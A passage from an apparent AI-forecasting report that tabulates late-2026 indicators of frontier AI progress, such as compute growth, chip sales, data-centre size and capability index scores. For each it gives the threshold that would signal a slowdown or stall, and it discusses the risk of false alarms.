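Other indicators pointed to a choice. OpenAI's compute spending was still roughly tripling each year, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI had also trained a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and reported that it and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the ECI.

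The pauses were too short to show in the index. At 15 points a year, the index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks. A pause across the whole frontier would have to last about ten weeks to leave the index 3 points below its trend, which is twice the usual scatter between models. When only one company pauses, its competitors can keep raising the record.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company with a disappointing model might prefer to call the delay a precaution. Independent evaluators with access to the unreleased model could check this. Without them, the next release offers some evidence. A company that kept experimenting during the pause should have improvements ready, so its next model should be close to the old trend.

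### Latest readings and thresholds

The table gives the latest readings available in early December 2026, some of which cover earlier periods. The thresholds are judgements based on the calculations above and the definitions of a slowdown and a stall.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Condition it fits | Threshold for changing a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Spending grows 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, before gains from better chips | None of the five | Below 2-fold growth over a year: slowdown. Below 1.3-fold: likely stall |
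| Research share | 56% at OpenAI in 2025; at least 66% at Anthropic in early 2026 | None of the five | Halves within a year: lost funding or a long pause |
| Chip sales | Computing power up 2.5-fold a year | None clearly; perhaps an early cost-driven slowdown | Below 1.5-fold for two quarters after Rubin sales begin: slowdown. Two quarterly falls: lost funding |
| Largest data centre | Record doubles every 7 months; planned sites imply 10 to 11 | Perhaps an early cost-driven slowdown | Hyperion slips by a year and no larger site opens: slowdown |
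| Software efficiency | About 3- to 3.5-fold a year, with wide intervals | Cannot tell | Below 2-fold in two successive estimates by the same method: slower progress |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls 13-fold, 5- to 10-fold or 1.7-fold a year, depending on the method | None clearly | Below 1.5-fold a year per task, for capabilities of the same age: software gains may have ended |
| Cost of running the best model | Up 3- to 18-fold a year to late 2025; about 3% of human cost at the 50% horizon | None of the five | Above 10% of human cost with small ECI gains: ceiling |
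| Gains per release | Best ECI score about 174 in November, up from 166 in September | None of the five | Below 11.25 points in 12 months: slowdown. Below 2.25 in 18 months: stall |
| Open-weight gap | 6 to 7 months in cyber; a few months to a year in general | None clearly | Gap in points halves within six months: slower frontier. Closes: possible stall |

The capability readings show no slowdown. If one is beginning, the first signs are in chip sales and the size of future data centres. Those signs fit slower growth in compute better than a stall. The most useful new evidence in early 2027 will be sales of Rubin chips and any change to Hyperion's opening date.

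A forecaster should not use a single threshold to decide whether progress has slowed or stalled. If each of the nine indicators had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 61%, and the chance of three or more would be 5%. In practice the errors are not fully independent, since many of these figures come from Epoch AI and several depend on the same chip sales or benchmarks. A forecaster should therefore look for agreement between at least one input and two measures of capability that share no tests.
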